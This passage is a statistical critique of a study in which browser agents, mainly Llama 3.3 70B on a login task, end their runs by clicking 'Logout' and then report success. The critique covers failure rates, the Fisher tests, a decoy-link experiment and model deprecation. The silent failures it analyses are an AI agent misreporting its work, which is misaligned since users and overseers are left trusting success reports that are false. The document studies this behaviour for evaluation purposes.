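| Session | Silent failures | Expected at 38.2% | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 of 10 | 3.8 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 4 of 10 | 3.8 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 1 of 10 | 3.8 | 3.37 |
| 4 | 5 of 10 | 3.8 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 6 of 10 | 3.8 | 2.01 |
| 6 | 4 of 10 | 3.8 | 0.01 |
| 7 | 4 of 9 | 3.4 | 0.15 |
| 8 | 8 of 20 | 7.6 | 0.03 |

The total is about 7.6. If the true rate never changed, the total would average about 7, which is the number of sessions minus one (the degrees of freedom). It would be 7.6 or more about 37 percent of the time. The results are therefore consistent with the agent having the same 38 percent chance of failing silently in every run.

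Adding sessions can only widen the gap between the lowest and highest session or leave it unchanged. For results drawn from one normal distribution, the expected gap is 1.7 standard deviations with three sessions and 2.8 with eight. The gap widened here as more sessions came in, which misled the author because more data should make an estimate converge. The estimate that should converge is the pooled rate, and its 95 percent Wilson interval is 29 to 49 percent.

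The test doesn't prove that the rate was constant. If the true rate had varied between sessions with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the total would average about 10, which is hard to distinguish reliably from 7 with eight small sessions. The author should report detecting no variation beyond chance, and give the pooled rate with its interval. This is a stronger result than the one in the post, which gives the 38 percent but treats it as unreliable.

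The author was still right to hold back an earlier figure of about 55 percent. It came from three sessions run before the configuration was final, so both chance and the settings could have affected it.

### Whether either model is better

The author argues that neither model in the main experiment is simply better. gpt-oss-120b had more silent failures than the other model on the counting task (20 against 18) but far fewer on the deletion task (2 against 12). The author infers that reliability is a property of the task and model together, not of the model alone.

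A reversal requires a real difference in each direction. Fisher's exact test checks each difference by calculating how often a split at least this uneven would occur if the same outcomes were assigned to the two models at random. On the counting task, only two of the 40 runs passed, both by Mistral Small. Once the first pass is assigned to a model, 19 of the remaining 39 runs belong to that model, so the chance that it also gets the second pass is 19/39. This gives a p-value of 0.49.

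The 40 runs of the deletion task include 14 silent failures, split 12 to 2. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 0.2 percent of the time. This row was the most striking of four, but multiplying the p-value by four still leaves it below 0.01. The difference in passes, 18 against 3, is larger because the five unfinished runs count as neither passes nor silent failures.

gpt-oss-120b did better on deletion, and the data don't show that it did worse on anything. The author considered whether the tasks simply differ in difficulty, and rejected that explanation because of the reversal. Without the reversal, that explanation fits the whole table. Login was too easy to separate the models, and the counting and dynamic-controls tasks were too hard, so gpt-oss-120b's advantage showed only on deletion.

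The author warns that the argument depends on one reversal and isn't very confident in it. But the warning is mostly about the deletion row, which is solid. The weak part is the counting row, where the models differ by only two runs. If the true pass rates there are 10 percent and zero, it would take about 80 runs of each model to show the difference.

### Moving the logout link

In the login runs that failed silently, Llama's last action was to click element 1, the "Logout" link. The author inserted three decoy links at the top of the page, which moved "Logout" to position 4, and confirmed the move with a script that called no model. None of the 26 runs on the altered page failed silently.

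Chance is very unlikely to explain this result. If the silent failure rate were exactly 38 percent, 26 runs without a silent failure would occur about four times in a million. The 38 percent is itself an estimate, so Fisher's test is the fairer comparison, and it gives a p-value of about 0.00004. The new rate isn't necessarily zero, because the upper bound from 26 clean runs is 11 percent.

It is less clear what the change shows about the cause. The author says nothing else changed, but the decoys also moved the text boxes and the login button, and gave the agent three harmless links to click. Putting the decoys at the bottom of the page would add links without moving anything. The logs could also show whether the agent still took an extra step and clicked a decoy. The author believes the agent still didn't know it had finished, and rightly describes the failure as displaced rather than fixed.

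The author also argues that position can't be the underlying cause, because "Logout" was in the same place for Mistral Small, which never clicked it. That doesn't follow, since one model may tend to click low-numbered elements and another may not. Elsewhere the author notes more carefully that Llama and Mistral Small differ in size, maker and serving system, so comparing them can't show which difference matters.

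### Mistakes the author disclosed

The author once claimed that this failure was a general property of browser agents, then built two new tasks to try to reproduce it. Neither produced a silent failure in ten runs. If a task also had a 38 percent failure rate, ten runs would all be clean less than 1 percent of the time. The author withdrew the claim and said so in the post. Ten clean runs rule out only rates above 26 percent, so lower rates remain possible.

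The post also describes five errors in the author's own measurements. One script was meant to test whether silent failures had a distinctive pattern, a fourth step that ended on element 1. It checked for the pattern only in runs already classed as silent failures and never labelled the passes, so it could only print 100 percent. The author had taken that result as confirmation. A new version labelled every run and found the pattern in 17 of 17 silent failures.

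Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, reports a similar mistake. The study measured how many repeats a result needs before its average settles close to the average of all the repeats. Every result was certain to meet this criterion eventually, because the two averages are identical once every repeat is included. Of the 98 cases, 48 met it only at that point. A simple precaution against both mistakes is to run the check on invented data that should fail it.

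Another error made the agent look better than it was. The author was testing whether changes to the page would affect the failure, but the scaffold leaked a description of each change into the agent's prompt. The description appeared at the step where the agent would otherwise have gone wrong, so it acted as a warning. Three conditions then produced no silent failures, and for a few hours the author believed that all three changes protected against the failure. After fixing the leak, the author found that two of the changes altered nothing the agent could see. One renamed the page's internal labels, which the agent never reads.

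The author deserves credit for these disclosures, but the errors suggest there may be others. The author acknowledges this and adds that two of the five errors were found only because the scaffold recorded the clicked element and the number of steps for other reasons. The author also says that nobody else has run the code.

### When the host withdraws the model

The author used Llama 3.3 70B through Groq, a company that runs models on its own servers, but Groq withdrew the model during the project. The author had planned to add a step in which the agent verifies its work, and to compare results before and after. The two remaining models pass the login task, so they have no failure for this step to fix. The author concludes that nobody can extend the 89 runs and that there is no longer a baseline for the comparison.

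The verification step can still be tested. According to Groq's *Model Deprecation* page, the company announced the change on 17 June 2026 and shut the model down on 16 August for free and developer accounts, but not for enterprise customers with a committed-spend contract. The model's weights are also public, under the licence on Meta's *Llama 3.3 70B Instruct* page. Anyone with enough computing power can run the login task on another server, measure a new baseline there and then test the verification step.

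Most researchers have lost access to Groq's particular way of running the model. The agent could act differently on another server, even at temperature 0. If about 38 percent of runs on a new host also failed silently, that would be good evidence that the behaviour comes from the model. If none did, the server could be the reason, but that would be hard to check without access to the old one.

The published logs of the 89 runs still support the claim that this agent logged itself out and reported success, and the count is still 34. But since the withdrawal, outsiders can no longer check the rate under the original conditions.

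A model name may also be unreliable shortly before the model is withdrawn. When Groq retired Llama 3.1 70B, it planned to answer requests for that model with Llama 3.3 for about a month before returning errors. An experiment running through that month could have changed models while the researcher's settings still showed the old name.

The author suspected that many published results face the same problem but had only this one case. Dong, Locatelli and colleagues (2026) have since provided evidence in *Critical Model Lifecycle Dependency for Scientific Progress*. They examined 74,029 papers on language processing and found that 20,575 used a closed model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Of those 20,575, 71.6 percent used at least one version that its maker had marked for retirement by June 2026, and 34.3 percent used at least one that had been shut down by then. Only 14 percent of the mentions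 of closed models gave an exact version.

With closed models the loss is worse than in the browser study, because no outsider has the weights. Losing a model can also leave an error unexplained. In Sarkar's study, four of the eight ranked models disappeared from the hosting service within ten weeks. Another model had never returned a usable answer, and Sarkar first assumed it was inaccessible. Sarkar later suspected a time limit in the study's own code, but could not check because that model had disappeared too.

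Dong and colleagues propose that papers state the exact model version, where the researchers accessed it, whether it is due for retirement, and how others could repeat the work after that. For a small study, this takes a sentence or two. If the host has announced a shutdown date, the team should also finish its baseline runs before then.

### The study in about 250 words

The left column below is a rewritten report of the whole study, and the right column gives the reason for each sentence.

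| Report | Reason |
|---|---|
| "A browser agent failed in 96 of 160 runs and never reported a failure." | It states the claim as a count and gives the number of failures, without which "never" means little. |
| "It reported success in 91 of the 96 and reached the step limit in the other five." | It corrects the statement that every failure was labelled a success. |
| "I had not predicted this, so it is exploratory." | The post mentions no earlier prediction. If the author has a dated one, this sentence should change. |
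| "I ran each of two models 20 times on each of four tasks." | Readers can see that 160 runs means only four tasks. |
| "Silent failures for Mistral Small and gpt-oss-120b were 0 and 0 on login, 18 and 20 on counting, 20 and 19 on dynamic controls, and 12 and 2 on deletion." | The total of 91 hides the fact that some combinations always passed and others always failed. |
| "Only the deletion task separates the models (Fisher p = 0.002)." | It replaces the claim of a reversal, which the counting task doesn't support. |
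| "My success check passed only 3 of the 80 counting and dynamic-controls runs; if it is too strict, I have overcounted silent failures, and regrading the saved runs by hand would show this." | This confound could remove most of the result, so it comes first, with its direction and a test. |
| "The agent may also report failures that are easier to see: when I cut the session during login, Mistral Small did so in 18 of 20 runs." | The exception limits the main claim, so it belongs next to it. |
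| "In a separate experiment on login, Llama 3.3 70B, hosted by Groq, failed silently in 34 of 89 runs (38%, 95% interval 29 to 49)." | "Separate" keeps these runs out of the 160. One interval is enough because the sessions vary no more than chance predicts. |
| "With three extra links at the top of the page, it did so in 0 of 26 (upper bound 11%)." | It describes what the author changed, without claiming to know why it worked. |
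| "Groq has since withdrawn the model from ordinary accounts, so most people would need another host to repeat this, which could change the rate." | It tells readers what they can still repeat and what might differ. |
| "A program checked the final page in every run, and I found five errors in my own measurements." | The check didn't rely on the agent's word, but the errors are a reason for some caution. |
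| "The code and logs are public, but nobody else has run the code." | Readers learn how far anyone has checked the work and how they could check it themselves. |

The rewritten report leaves out the author's broadest idea, that reliability is a property of a task and a model together, because it rests on two passes in the counting task. The idea may well be true, and the full post is a good place to discuss it, but a short report should focus on what the runs support.
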